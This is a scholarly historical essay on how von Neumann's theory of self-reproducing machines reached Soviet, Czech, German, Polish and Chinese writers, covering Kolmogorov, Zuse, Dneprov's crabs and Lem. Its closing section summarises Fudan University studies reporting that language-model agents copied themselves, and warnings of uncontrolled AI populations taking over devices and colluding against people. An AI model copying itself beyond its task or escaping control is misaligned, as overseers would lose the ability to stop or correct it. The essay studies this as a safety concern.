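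Kolmogorov's text gives little evidence that he borrowed directly from von Neumann. It does not mention a description separate from the machine, the double use of that description, or a complexity threshold. The crystal example is not evidence either, because von Neumann's comments on crystals were in the Illinois lectures, still unpublished in 1961. The closest resemblance is that both men asked whether reproduction can lead to better machines, but that question is obvious to anyone who compares machines with evolving organisms. In an outline for a work on the foundations of cybernetics, found among his papers, Kolmogorov put reproduction next to the chemical basis of life and attributed improvement through variation and selection to Darwin. The outline ends with "artificial living beings", again without naming von Neumann.

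Most likely, Kolmogorov knew, at least from general discussion, that someone had shown self-reproducing machines to be possible, and built his own argument about what materialists should conclude. His case for defining life by function does not depend on von Neumann, and no one has proven that even his question about reproduction came directly from von Neumann.

Tondl lists both the Moscow book with the Hixon lecture and the Russian edition of *Automata Studies* among his sources, but he mentions von Neumann only in connection with building reliable systems from unreliable parts. Kopřiva, who wrote in the same language, had based his account of the self-reproducing automaton on the same Moscow book a year earlier.

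Soviet readers could also encounter the idea through Wiener, an American. Kolman quoted a lecture in which Wiener said that cybernetic devices could reproduce themselves and produce better and better devices. Kolman's readers would have had no reason to connect this idea with von Neumann.

### Who thought such machines dangerous

Kolmogorov did not see such machines as a danger. He acknowledged that people found it repellent to think of a human being as a finite system that could be encoded and sent by telegraph, but he called the fear of automata imitating humans senseless. He said people should be pleased that they could create such complex things, when not long ago simple arithmetic had seemed lofty and incomprehensible.

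His one reference to a hostile machine was to a fictional one, in Stanisław Lem's story "The Friend", from the collection *The Invasion from Aldebaran*. He recommended the story as interesting and witty, and said it was about a machine that wants to control humanity. He mentioned it while discussing forms of intelligence unlike our own, and contrasted this kind of imagination with the Soviet novelist Ivan Yefremov's belief that all highly developed beings would have roughly human faces. He did not ask whether a real machine might also want to control humanity.

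In his contribution to the volume by Berg and colleagues, the writer Sever Gansovsky asked whether machine civilisation might replace ours as the next step in evolution and drive humanity from the Earth. He thought there was probably nothing to fear. A machine could memorise *War and Peace* and supply the next line on request, he argued, but the novel would mean nothing to it unless it had loved, hated and made friends. To become a personality, it would need a stable society of its own kind, and he considered it "quite hypothetical" that people could create one. Self-reproducing machines would be the obvious way for such a society to begin, but he did not discuss them. He also assumed that a machine would need a personality to displace people, although machines could do so by multiplying and using up space or materials.

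Kolman came closest to giving a warning when he reported one from Wiener. Wiener had told his audience the legend of the golem, a clay servant that a rabbi in Prague made to chop wood and carry water. One day the rabbi went out without stopping it, and it chopped up his furniture and flooded his home. Kolman compared the story with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which artificial workers revolt. In the passage Kolman quoted, Wiener's concern was partly social. He said that complicated machines break down easily and need well-educated people to look after them, and that such people do not like to submit to someone else's will. He thought society might fall apart even without a revolt of the machines.

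According to Kolman, Wiener also told him in Naples in the autumn of 1964 that he was tormented by the thought that cybernetics might help to destroy humanity. The date must be wrong, since Wiener had died that March, but the fear fits Kolman's description of computers used in nuclear weapons systems. Kolman replied that Wiener, who was not a Marxist, had failed to see that capitalism was to blame. Under communism, he argued, people would accept the discipline of the collective as their own will, and technology would no longer enslave or kill them.

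This reply covers workers who resist automation and governments that build weapons, but not the golem, which had no capitalist owner and was only continuing the work its maker had given it.

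## Mathematics and engineering of self-reproduction outside the United States

While philosophers in Moscow and Prague argued about whether a machine could be alive, specialists treated von Neumann's result as settled and asked narrower questions, such as how large a reproducing machine must be and how simple its cells can be. The German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse approached self-reproduction as a manufacturing problem and may have started working on it before von Neumann did.

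### Ofman's universal automaton

The Soviet mathematician Yuri Ofman asked how large a general-purpose machine must be to simulate a self-reproducing one. *Simulation of a Self-Reproducing System on a Universal Automaton* (Ofman, 1966), which a Moscow journal received in July 1965, describes a universal automaton of n log² n stages, arranged in succession. It can simulate any self-reproducing automaton of at most n stages.

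For an automaton with 1,024 stages, log n is 10 in base 2 and its square is 100, so the universal machine needs 102,400 stages, or 100 for each stage of the automaton. For an automaton with a million stages, it needs about 400 million, or 400 for each stage. The number per stage only quadruples, although the automaton is almost a thousand times larger.

This is a modest requirement for a general machine. A particular automaton has fixed connections, but a machine that can imitate all such automata must be able to reproduce any pattern of connections. For an automaton with n stages, a crude design with a switch between every two stages would need about n² switches, or a trillion for a million stages.

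Ofman's machine simulates reproduction by passing through states that represent the original automaton and its copies. Unlike a universal constructor, it builds nothing. The result shows that an ordinary computer can follow the course of reproduction if it is large enough. The work had little influence. An English translation came out in the same year, but only one later article is on record as citing it.

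Ofman could have taken the general idea from the Russian translation of the Hixon lecture. By 1965 Soviet specialists could also read about the grid in "Cellular Automata", a twelve-page paper by Burks in a Moscow volume edited by M. A. Gavrilov. It appeared a year before his English edition of von Neumann and six years before the Russian translation of that edition. Burks later reused some of the paper's figures to explain von Neumann's design in English. A Soviet author could therefore have known about the grid in 1965 without a personal contact in America.

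### Automata and organisms in Prague

Zdeněk Wünsch worked in the cybernetics department of Charles University's medical faculty. He opened "Reprodukující se automaty", his 1968 survey for Czech readers, by writing that von Neumann had essentially solved the reproduction of automata, but that the reproduction of organisms was still an open problem in many respects. Biology had inspired von Neumann's question, but it was uncertain whether his answer would be useful to biologists.

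One reason for doubt is that the designer places a finished automaton in the grid at the start. The model shows that such a machine can reproduce, but it doesn't explain how anything so complex could arise. Wünsch suspected that this problem was inseparable from the question of whether automata can evolve.

He also thought two of von Neumann's requirements were open to dispute for real systems: a universal constructor and offspring that stay inactive until complete. A bacterium meets neither, since it makes only bacteria and its chemistry keeps running while it divides. Biologists could compare von Neumann's tape with the nucleic acids that carry heredity, but Wünsch called the idea of a passive, complete description of an organism plausible and debatable.

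Wünsch doubted that the tape held a complete description even in the automaton. The American biologist Robert Rosen had argued in 1959 that self-reproducing automata involve a logical paradox, because one cannot define a machine by its products if it is one of them. Wünsch replied that the tape is more like a set of instructions for a particular machine in a particular grid. The grid supplies the rules and the properties of the cells, so the instructions can leave them out.

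The newer designs in his survey show how much the grid can supply:

| Design | States per cell | Effect on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | 29 | Cumbersome, with a description that fills 250 pages |
| Edgar Codd | 8 | Built up through several levels of components |
| Michael Arbib | 2²⁷⁹, or about 10⁸⁴ | Very simple, because each cell is itself a complex machine |

Codd also found that cells with two states cannot support reproduction directly, although a grid of such cells can simulate his eight-state grid. A designer can thus move complexity between the machine and its surroundings. Wünsch asked which of these solutions lay at von Neumann's threshold, and what exactly "minimal complexity" meant. He had no answer, but he expected the threshold to differ from one grid to another.

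In Codd's design, the parent machine first lays down an inert pattern of 0s and 1s, the same symbols it uses on its tape. A signal then runs along each line of 1s and surrounds it with a sheath of 2s, which works like insulation on a wire. Further signals create the junctions that let the new machine perform logical operations. Wünsch could reproduce entries from Codd's table of rules because he had Codd's 1965 technical report from the University of Michigan. His references also include reports by Burks and James Thatcher and a manuscript by Arbib, so unpublished American work on the theory was reaching Prague by 1968.

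One result in the survey bears on Kolmogorov's question about whether machines could improve from one generation to the next. The logician John Myhill showed that a finite program may allow endless improvement in successive generations without random mutation. For example, a machine that proves theorems from a list of axioms could give its offspring the same list plus the statement that the list is consistent, which by Gödel's theorem the parent could not prove. If the axioms are sound, each generation can prove more than its parent could, even though the rule for adding axioms never changes. This improvement is narrow, and Myhill's theory was too abstract to help an engineer choose parts.

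### Repair, molecules and processors

In Sweden, Lars Löfgren worked on machines that repair themselves. Wünsch cites two of his papers, "Kinematic and Tessellation Models of Self-Repair" (1962) and "Self-Repair as a Computability Concept in the Theory of Automata" (1963). The first title refers to both of von Neumann's models, the kinematic one with floating parts and the cellular one on a grid, also called a tessellation. Löfgren's subject also follows from von Neumann's concern with faults. Wünsch treats self-repair and reproduction as two ways a sufficiently complex machine can overcome its tendency to degenerate.

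Repair brings back the problem of self-inspection, which von Neumann had avoided by using a tape. The machine must find its own faulty part, and the fault may be in the part that inspects the machine.

In Japan, Motoyosi Sugita represented the chemical reactions that regulate a cell as a logical circuit, in articles for the *Journal of Theoretical Biology* from 1961 onwards. In 1963 he wrote of a "molecular automaton". This is close to von Neumann's habit of treating organisms as systems of switches, but Sugita covered only part of von Neumann's subject, because he described how a cell is regulated and not how instructions could be used to build one. By then biologists had also found that genes switch one another on and off, so automata theory was not Sugita's only possible source for the idea.

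In the 1970s Tamás Legendi and fellow engineers in Szeged, Hungary, used the grid as a plan for hardware. They designed cellular processors, computers made of many identical simple units that all work at once and exchange signals with their neighbours. This continued the study of cellular automata but left out reproduction, which does not help a processor calculate quickly.

### Zuse's technical germ cell

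Zuse (1910–1995) was a civil engineer from Berlin who completed the Z3, a working program-controlled computer, in 1941. On 28 May 1957 the Technical University of Berlin awarded him an honorary doctorate. In his lecture for the occasion, *Gedanken zur Automation und zum Problem der technischen Keimzelle* ("Thoughts on Automation and the Problem of the Technical Germ Cell"; Zuse, 1957), he proposed a workshop that could rebuild itself.

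In a self-reproducing workshop, no machine has to copy itself alone, as long as the machines can together make every machine in the workshop. Taylor and Dorin (2020) call this condition closure in *Rise of the Self-Replicators*. Suppose the workshop has a furnace, a lathe and a milling machine. If the lathe needs a finely ground part, the workshop also needs a grinder, and the other machines must be able to make another grinder. The set of machines is complete when making them requires no machine from outside the workshop.

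Zuse wanted to find the simplest workshop from which a complete industrial plant could "crystallize". This minimal set of machines was his technical germ cell. He compared it to the axioms of mathematics, from which a whole theory can be derived.

Zuse also imagined the germ cell building a slightly smaller copy of itself, which would build a still smaller one, until the line ended in a microscopic "real germ cell". If each copy were half as long as its parent, a workshop ten metres long would have a descendant of about one centimetre after ten generations and one of about a hundredth of a millimetre after twenty. Engineers could then run the sequence in reverse by planting a factory like a seed, supplying raw materials and energy, and letting it grow to full size.

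Zuse acknowledged that different scales would require different physical principles and manufacturing methods, and he left that problem to future research. The problem is severe because his workshops would have to become more accurate in every generation just to make the same parts smaller. Artobolevsky and Kobrinsky would soon point out how hard it is to make a machine tool accurate to one more decimal place. Taylor and Dorin note that Zuse also did not discuss the information and control that the process would need. Near the end of the lecture, he asked his audience to forgive him for letting his imagination range so far.

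Zuse returned to the subject after a decade of other work. A typescript of *Über sich selbst reproduzierende Systeme* ("On Self-Reproducing Systems") is dated 2 November 1966 (Zuse, 1966), and he published an article under the same title in a German computing journal the next year (Zuse, 1967). His main new concept was the *Rahmen*, or frame, which is everything a system must receive from outside to reproduce. The frame may include raw materials, energy, tools, finished parts and information. The less a system needs from its frame, the more autonomous it is.

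This covers the factory that makes its own lathes but buys its motors or control computers. An engineer can list what such a factory still buys and try to shorten the list, without having to decide whether the factory "really" reproduces itself. Zuse hoped to shorten it by standardising parts. He was willing to leave information and control in the frame, although he saw that people might then object to the word "self-reproducing".

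Zuse also tried to build part of a self-reproducing system, an automatic assembly line called the SRS 72. *Selbstreproduzierende Maschinen* ("Self-Reproducing Machines"; Eibisch, 2016) describes this project. Zuse wrote a final report, *Montagestraße im Rahmen sich selbst reproduzierender Systeme* (Zuse, 1972), but according to Taylor and Dorin he continued until 1974, then gave up for unknown reasons, apparently before the machine worked. The assembly line was only a starting point, since a self-reproducing system also needs machines to make the parts.

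### When Zuse had the idea

The 1957 lecture is the earliest printed version, and Zuse Institute Berlin's *Assembly Line Self-Replicating Systems* dates the concept to that year. If this lecture were the only evidence, Zuse could have taken the idea from America, since the Hixon lecture and the articles by Kemeny and Moore were already in print. He was not cut off from American work, as he had done business with the American computer manufacturer Remington Rand.

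But Taylor and Dorin report that Zuse's handwritten notebooks of 1941 contain similar comments. They cite these to show that he did not get his miniature seeds from "Autofac", a 1955 story by the American writer Philip K. Dick about an automatic factory that launches such seeds into space. The date also rules out von Neumann as a source, because he first described the parts of his machine to friends in 1948. Elsewhere in the book, Taylor and Dorin write that Zuse started thinking about self-reproducing machines in the 1950s. Both statements can be true only if the notebooks contain a hint of the idea and Zuse developed it later. A transcription of the entries would show how much of the germ cell was already there. A biographical article from EBSCO places his thoughts about self-replicating machinery in space even earlier, in his student years, but an encyclopaedia article is weak evidence.

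Because of the war, Zuse and von Neumann are unlikely to have borrowed from each other at that time. In his address on Zuse's early computers in *Dokumentation der Kolloquiums zu Ehren von Prof. Dr. e.h. Konrad Zuse* (Ceruzzi, Jessen and colleagues, 1979), the historian Paul Ceruzzi described how secrecy kept news of Zuse's work from leaving Germany. He found no evidence that von Neumann took any ideas about computer design from Zuse.

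It is less clear when Zuse learned of von Neumann's theory. He certainly knew it by 2 October 1987, when he compared it with his own in a talk at Lund in Sweden, but a change in his vocabulary suggests an earlier date. In 1957 he wrote of a "germ cell", but by 1966 he had adopted "self-reproducing systems", which is much closer to the terms used in the English literature. Eibisch discusses von Neumann's influence on Zuse in a chapter about Zuse's theory that the universe is a kind of cellular computer, separate from the chapter on the germ cell. One would expect the cellular theory to owe something to von Neumann, since Zuse's universe and von Neumann's automaton both consist of cells.

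Zuse does not seem to have claimed priority for self-reproduction. In the Lund talk, which appears in IEEE Computer Society's *Konrad Zuse*, he said that he had approached the concept "differently from John von Neumann", who had treated it with pure mathematics. As an engineer, Zuse was more interested in the conditions for building such a system. He usually claimed priority more readily. In the same talk he called the Z3 the first properly functioning computer in the world, and said that his 1938 diary described storing programs and data in one memory, ten years before von Neumann and his colleagues produced such a machine. If he had thought that von Neumann had merely repeated his idea of self-reproduction, he would probably have said so there.

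### The two designs compared

| Feature | Von Neumann | Zuse |
|---|---|---|
| What reproduces | A single automaton | A group of different machines |
| Separate description | On a tape | Not discussed in 1957; outside the system in 1967 |
| Double use of the description | The machine follows it, then copies it | No equivalent |
| Lower limit | A threshold below which machines make only simpler ones | The simplest workshop that can grow into a full plant |
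| Change between generations | Random changes to the description | Planned changes in size and complexity |
| Supplies | Ready-made parts | Ideally only raw materials and energy |
| Other products | Any machine in its class | Other machines and whole factories |

Von Neumann and Zuse both held that a self-reproducing machine should be able to make other things as well. Von Neumann took this idea from Turing's universal machine, while Zuse reasoned that a factory has to sell something. Both were also interested in the simplest machine that could reproduce itself, but Zuse was setting engineers a design problem and did not predict that lines of simpler workshops would degenerate.

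Zuse's proposal contains none of the features that would be strong evidence that he drew on von Neumann. It does not use the description twice and has no theory of mutation, and its shrinking workshops do not appear in von Neumann's work. An independent origin is therefore the best explanation, even if the notebooks of 1941 turn out to contain only a sentence or two.

Machines that multiply were an old idea among engineers. *An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"* (Taylor, 2024) describes the German-born inventor Johann Adolph Etzler, who in 1833 planned simple machines that would make more machines, along with the moulds for casting their parts. His financial plan assumed a tenfold increase every year. Etzler's work had long been forgotten, and nothing suggests that Zuse knew it. But it shows that a person could conceive of self-reproducing machines from workshop practice, without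 a theory of automata.

Von Neumann's influence is much easier to trace in the mathematical work than in the engineering, partly because the mathematics depended on his definitions. Wünsch states in his opening pages that von Neumann was the first to formulate the problem, and he could hardly have done otherwise, because the grid, the universal constructor and the conditions for success were all von Neumann's. An engineer doesn't need these definitions to notice that machine tools make machine tools. Zuse wrote that the practical problems, which von Neumann had set aside, were for him "the actual bottlenecks".

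Neither Wünsch nor Zuse seems to have worried about losing control of such machines. Wünsch reported Myhill's endlessly improving automata as a surprising theorem and did not discuss what their makers would do about them. Zuse ended his 1957 lecture hoping that germ cells might build computers, which might evolve until they were better than people at invention and mathematics. Ten years later he proposed keeping information and control outside the reproducing system because this was easier to build. The arrangement would also have let an operator stop the system by withholding instructions, and Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle later recommended something similar as a safeguard.

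## Machines that multiply out of control

Runaway replication happens when machines copy themselves beyond their builders' control. Self-reproduction alone is not enough. If a factory builds a second factory and the owner can switch off both, the replication is still under control.

Writers often mix runaway replication with two other fears. In a robot revolt, machines turn against people, which they can do without reproducing. In an intelligence explosion, an idea that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965, a machine designs a more intelligent machine, which designs a better one still, and this could happen inside a single building. The golem in Wiener's lecture was also out of control, but there was only one golem. Machines can multiply out of control without hostility or intelligence, as locusts do when they strip a field.

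Foreign authors could learn from von Neumann's published work how machines might reproduce, but the fear of what such machines might do next was much older than his work.

### Breeding machines before von Neumann

In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), the English writer Samuel Butler described a country whose people had destroyed most of their machines for fear that the machines would evolve and supplant them. One of the country's philosophers considers the objection that machines cannot breed because they need people to make them. He replies that red clover cannot breed without bumblebees, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. He adds that a steam engine does not have to make another steam engine itself, since special machines "breed" each part and assembling the parts is another department of the same system. Zuse's workshop, in which the machines collectively make every machine,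 follows the same principle.

Butler's machines evolve because people keep improving them, so people lose control gradually and in comfort. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter in Taylor and Dorin's book, follows his themes through early twentieth-century fiction. E. M. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence on his story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people depend on a machine that repairs itself until its repair system fails. The chapter also notes a likeness between Butler's work and that of the Czech writer Karel Čapek, but gives no evidence that Butler influenced him.

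In Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), a factory mass-produces robots from artificial living matter to replace human workers. The robots do most of the factory's work but cannot have offspring, and the formula for the living matter is kept in a safe. After a scientist gives some of them more humanlike feelings, the robots rebel. Human births have meanwhile stopped, and soon the only people left alive are those besieged in the factory. These survivors hope to bargain with the formula, because the robots will wear out and die without it, but one of the survivors, Helena, has already burned it.

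*R.U.R.* is therefore a story of revolt in which replication fails. It matters for tracing debts to von Neumann because its formula is a written description separate from the machines it describes. Taylor and Dorin's chapter compares the formula to the robots' DNA. The comparison is only half right, because the robots use the formula only as a recipe. No robot carries a copy, and making a new robot doesn't include copying the formula. Von Neumann's automaton both follows its description and duplicates it, so each descendant has its own copy. Still, a Czech author of the 1960s who wrote about machines built from a secret recipe could have taken the idea from Čapek rather than from von Neumann.

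Other writers added reproduction without human help. In "Automata" (1929), by the British author S. Fowler Wright, machines reproduce, design their own offspring and replace humanity. That year the British scientist J. D. Bernal imagined inhabited globes in space that would build more globes and compete for sunlight and asteroid material. He expected people to use artificial life as a servant and not to let it evolve freely "except for experimental purposes". By 1930, writers had described machines that reproduce, vary, compete for resources and displace people, so the presence of any one of these ideas in a later author's work is not enough to show a link to von Neumann.

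### Dneprov's metal crabs

In Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* (1958), an experiment of the kind Bernal allowed for goes wrong. Anatoly Dneprov was the pen name of Anatoly Mitskevich (1919–1975). Larque Press' *International Science Fiction No. 2* (2018) describes him as a distinguished physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In the story, a military engineer named Cookling and a lieutenant named Bud land on a small desert island with crates of iron, copper and zinc. They spread the metal around the island, burying some of it in heaps, and release one mechanical crab weighing about three kilograms. Cookling says they have come "to test Darwin's theory".

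Donka Stankova's Bulgarian translation of the story (1985) includes the full account of how the crabs reproduce. A crab turns the mirror on its back towards the sun, and a silicon battery converts the light into electricity. The crab cuts pieces from an ingot with an electric arc and feeds them into its mouth, which is a small workshop. A second pair of pincers takes out the finished parts, and the crab assembles them on a platform that slides out from under its body. It gets silicon for the new battery by heating beach sand. Cookling explains that a lathe can make parts for another lathe, and that this gave him the idea of a machine that makes a complete copy of itself.

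One crab becomes eight in a day, and Cookling expects 64 the next day and 512 the day after. He predicts more than ten million within ten days, which would take 30,000 tons of metal. His figures are too low, because at that rate the crabs would pass ten million on the eighth day and reach 8¹⁰, or about 1.07 billion, on the tenth, which would take more than three million tons.

Cookling wants to release the crabs in an enemy's territory, where they would eat tanks, guns and aircraft. Bud asks what will happen when the crabs have finished and crawl home. Cookling treats this as a separate problem and says he can control their work with a code, so that anyone who knows it can stop them at the border.

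Nobody on the island has such a code, and the crabs prove hard to stop by force. If the population grows eightfold a day, people would have to destroy seven of every eight crabs daily to keep it steady. Even that would not be enough in the story, because the crabs use broken ones as scrap metal. When Bud smashes one with a crowbar, others rush to cut it up and build new crabs from the pieces. He later disables at least 150 by breaking their mirrors, with the same result.

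The crabs have no stored description. Each parent has a device that compares the copy with the parent's own construction. Cookling points out that no factory can make two identical balls for a bearing, so every copy will differ slightly. Because each crab copies its immediate parent and not the original, the differences accumulate. Crabs that copy badly will fail to reproduce, and the others will use them as material. Cookling therefore plans to wait for the metal to run out and let the crabs fight, rather than draw up an improved design.

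When the metal is gone, the crabs wander aimlessly until Cookling throws them some cobalt, which makes them attack one another. Small, fast crabs with large mirrors and no storage batteries win the fights during the afternoon. At sunset they stop moving, and slow giants eat them and build even larger offspring. This annoys Cookling, since a slow giant is useless for sabotage. Then the crabs start to follow him but ignore Bud. One of the giants seizes Cookling by the neck, and Bud realises too late that it is attracted to Cookling's metal teeth. An electric spark from the crab kills Cookling.

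Cookling loses control over the direction of the crabs' evolution. He wants selection to produce better weapons, but it favors whatever helps a crab reproduce on that island. Selection could also defeat his stop code. If a copying error disabled the code in one crab, that crab would go on reproducing after the others had stopped. Nothing in the story suggests that the crabs are rebelling out of hatred for Cookling or getting cleverer. Their numbers are also limited, because the island's metal runs out within days.

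Bud, left alone on the beach, thinks that such machines are not bad in themselves and that people could steer their evolution toward a decent purpose, such as extracting metal, though his own experience gives him little reason for this confidence.

#### Did Dneprov know von Neumann's work?

The Bulgarian edition dates the original to 1958. Schlock Value's *“Crabs Take Over the Island” by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021) tentatively dates it to 1959. Both dates are earlier than the Russian translation of the Hixon lecture, so Dneprov would have needed to read English, hear about the theory from a colleague, or find a Russian account that no one has yet identified. None of these would have been difficult for a physicist in the Academy of Sciences. The story mentions Darwin but not von Neumann, though in a work of fiction this is little evidence that Dneprov didn't know the theory.

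The story's content is better evidence, and it suggests that Dneprov did not draw on von Neumann. The crabs have no tape, they do not use a description twice, and there is no complexity threshold. They reproduce by inspecting a body, a method that von Neumann considered and rejected. In von Neumann's design, offspring do not inherit damage to the parent's body, whereas a crab that lost a pincer and then used its own body as the model would have offspring with a pincer missing. Von Neumann's discussion of copying by inspection was not published until 1966, so Dneprov cannot have taken the idea from the published text.

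Some details do resemble Moore's artificial living plants, which were also to run on sunlight at the seashore and take their silicon from the beach. The silicon most strongly suggests a borrowing, because the plot doesn't need it. But a physicist would know without reading Moore that sand contains silicon and that solar batteries use it, and a desert island already has a beach and plenty of sun. Taylor and Dorin see echoes of another American work, Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953), in which robot weapons make and redesign themselves during a war between East and West. Unlike Dneprov's crabs, however, Dick's robots come to resemble people, and nobody has shown that a copy of Dick's story reached Dneprov.

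Dneprov therefore probably did not take the idea directly from von Neumann. He may have got it indirectly, through Moore's plants or a retelling of them, or he may have put the story together from Darwin and machine tools. A letter or interview in which he said what he had read would show which.

In June 1968 a magazine published in English the Soviet author's story about evolving machines, two years after Burks's edition had made the whole of von Neumann's theory available.

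### Lem's deserted planet

In *The Invincible* (1964), a novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006), machines have evolved unsupervised for millions of years. A spaceship lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship. Lauda, a scientist on board, hypothesizes that visitors from another star system once landed there and died, but that their automata survived and fought the planet's native life, then one another. The winners were tiny machines that the crew call "flies". They gather in swarms, produce powerful electromagnetic fields and can reduce a human being to the mental state of an infant.

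The American literary critic N. Katherine Hayles explained this evolution in a foreword to the 2020 edition, *Stanisław Lem's Prescient Vision of Artificial Life*. The automata live on solar power, and smaller machines need less of it, so selection favours small size. A single fly has hardly any intelligence, but a swarm can behave in complex ways if each member follows a few simple rules. Dneprov's crabs also run on sunlight, but the giants win because the small crabs cannot store energy for the night. Both outcomes are reasonable, which shows how much the result depends on details that a designer might overlook.

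The machines of Regis III have escaped their builders' control in the sense that their builders are dead. They neither rebel nor use up the planet by multiplying. Their evolution is the opposite of an intelligence explosion, since the machines that won out managed with less intelligence. Lem was interested in what people should do when they meet something they can neither understand nor defeat. Rohan, the ship's navigator, concludes that "not everything everywhere is for us".

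| | Von Neumann's automaton | Dneprov's crabs | Lem's flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What guides the copying | A coded description | The parent's own body | Not explained |
| Source of inherited change | Errors in the description | Errors in the copied body | Not explained |
| Energy | Left out | Sunlight, with or without a battery | Sunlight |
| What selection favours | Left open | Speed by day, then size | Small size |
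| Role of complexity | Needed to avoid degeneration | None stated | Simpler machines win |

Lem postulated that the automata could make modified copies of themselves, without explaining how. Hayles compares this with von Neumann, who, she writes, imagined metal parts that floated on a lake and could assemble themselves. This misdescribes von Neumann's model, in which the parts float passively until a complete machine joins them together. If the parts could assemble themselves, he would not have needed a universal constructor.

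The novel has none of the distinctive features of von Neumann's theory. Lem's automata become smaller and simpler over millions of years and still reproduce, which is hard to reconcile with von Neumann's complexity threshold. A defender of von Neumann could reply that the swarm as a whole must stay above the threshold, not the single fly. Lauda does not raise this question in his hypothesis.

### What Lem had read

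Lem's access to von Neumann's work is much easier to establish than Dneprov's. *Between an Animal and a Machine* (Majewski 2018) describes a seminar for young researchers that Mieczysław Choynowski ran at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Choynowski wrote to institutions in the United States and Canada asking for books, and Lem told the interviewer Stanisław Bereś that he learned English to read them. He started with Wiener's *Cybernetics* and a dictionary, "almost like Champollion deciphering the hieroglyphs".

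In his introduction to that book, Wiener recalls the wartime discussions that led to cybernetics, and Majewski notes that von Neumann was one of the mathematicians who took part. Lem would therefore have met the name early. Majewski also writes that Lem's own texts mention von Neumann, Turing and Kolmogorov, though in that passage he does not say which texts or in what context. Lem's *Dialogi* ("Dialogues"), published in 1957, is a likely place to look, because Lem said it came out of his fascination with cybernetics.

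Lem's treatise on the future of technology, *Summa Technologiae*, came out in 1964, the same year as *The Invincible*. Neither the bibliography nor the index of Joanna Zylinska's English translation (2013) lists von Neumann. The bibliography includes Wiener, Ashby, Turing's essay on machine intelligence and several Soviet articles on cybernetics, so Lem could use sources in English and Russian, the two languages in which the Hixon lecture was available by then.

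The missing index entry proves little, because the index also leaves out Kemeny, whom Lem names in a note. The note belongs to a passage about libraries and cites Kemeny on the difficulty of sorting scientific publications. It therefore does not show that Lem had read Kemeny's article on von Neumann's self-reproducing machine, which had made the machine widely known.

### Lem's upper limit on complexity

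*Summa Technologiae* comes closest to von Neumann in a long note on reliability. Lem writes that a system of 500 elements, all of which must work, is only 1 per cent reliable if each element is 99 per cent reliable. The exact figure is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If an engineer installs two of each element and only one in each pair has to work, a pair fails once in 10,000 times. The system's reliability then rises to about 95 per cent, but it needs 500 extra elements.

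Lem did not think that engineers could continue in this way indefinitely. He compared the problem to a steel cable so long that it breaks under its own weight, however thick it is. He doubted that technology would ever get past what he called a "threshold of reliability" and outdo the solutions found in living things. He mentioned digital machines with hundreds of billions or trillions of elements as examples of systems that might be too complex to work.

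This threshold is easy to confuse with von Neumann's, which was the minimum complexity he thought a machine needed to make another as complex as itself. Lem's was a maximum, beyond which he thought a machine could not keep working. If both were right, self-reproducing machines would have to stay between the two limits. Lem's limit also applies to machines that do not reproduce, because it is about reliability in general.

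In the note, Lem observed that a pilot or driver can often compensate for a fault, whereas an automatic system has nobody to do so. Unattended machines on a deserted planet should therefore break down sooner than those with a crew. He argued that natural evolution gets around this partly through repair and spare capacity, and partly because it can waste sperm and eggs as long as enough survive to continue the species. The flies of *The Invincible* could last for the same reason, since each fly is simple and disposable and the swarm can lose a great many and carry on.

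At the end of the note, Lem asks whether the universe might work by building relatively reliable systems from unreliable parts. The phrase is very close to the title of von Neumann's lectures on reliable organisms, which had been in print in English and Russian since 1956. But by 1964 reliability was an established branch of engineering, and Lem cites a 1960 textbook by Dimitris Chorafas as his authority. The wording probably goes back to von Neumann, but Lem may not have known that.

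The later commentary *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, by nworbmot, credits *Summa Technologiae* with anticipating modern machine learning, because Lem expected machine intelligence to evolve rather than be designed. This fits *The Invincible*, where nobody designed the most successful machines. The judgement relies on hindsight, and it is not evidence of Lem's sources.

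Lem knew of von Neumann and could have read his theory, but *The Invincible* does not depend on it. The plot needs only natural selection and machines that make machines, and both ideas had been available since Butler. Von Neumann probably had an indirect influence on Lem's treatment of reliability in *Summa Technologiae*. Showing that he also influenced its treatment of self-reproduction would require a passage where Lem has a machine use its description twice or sets a minimum level of complexity.

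### Copying as a red line in China

Chinese researchers have recently studied self-replication as a practical AI safety problem. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI systems based on two openly available language models could make working copies of themselves when told to.

Their introduction begins by crediting von Neumann with proposing, in the late 1940s, the question of whether a machine can replicate itself, and the 1966 book is the first item in their references. Neither Kolmogorov's lecture nor Dneprov's story acknowledges him as fully. But their account simplifies his question, which was how a machine could make another that was no simpler than itself. They add that digital technology was then too immature to raise safety concerns, and move straight on to 2017.

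After that, they draw mainly on English-language work on AI safety. They cite the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines agreed at a conference in California in 2017, and the safety policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their definition of successful replication comes from existing studies of dangerous AI capabilities. For the idea that rogue AI systems might form populations and conspire against people, they cite *Life 3.0*, a book by the Swedish-American physicist Max Tegmark. Only the first sentence of the paper's introduction depends on von Neumann.

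The mechanism resembles von Neumann's, though the resemblance comes from ordinary computing. A computer can run a program's files and can also copy them without interpreting them, so the files serve both purposes of von Neumann's description. But an AI system that copies itself builds no machine. It is closer to the program that prints itself, and the computer takes the place of the reservoir of parts. The system can multiply only as far as the computers it can use allow. Pan and colleagues left the harder case, in which a system must earn money and obtain hardware before it copies itself, for later work. Their result therefore concerns self-reproduction, and runaway replication would also require a system to secure its own supplies.

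They nevertheless warned of an "uncontrolled population of AIs" that might take over more devices and collude against humanity. This warning combines runaway replication with revolt, but runaway replication does not imply revolt. In Dneprov's story, for example, the crabs kill their inventor without colluding.

A follow-up published in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, again reported that existing AI systems could replicate without human help. It places the work among studies of what the most advanced AI systems can do, and explains that replication matters because it plays a role in the usual accounts of how people might lose control of AI.

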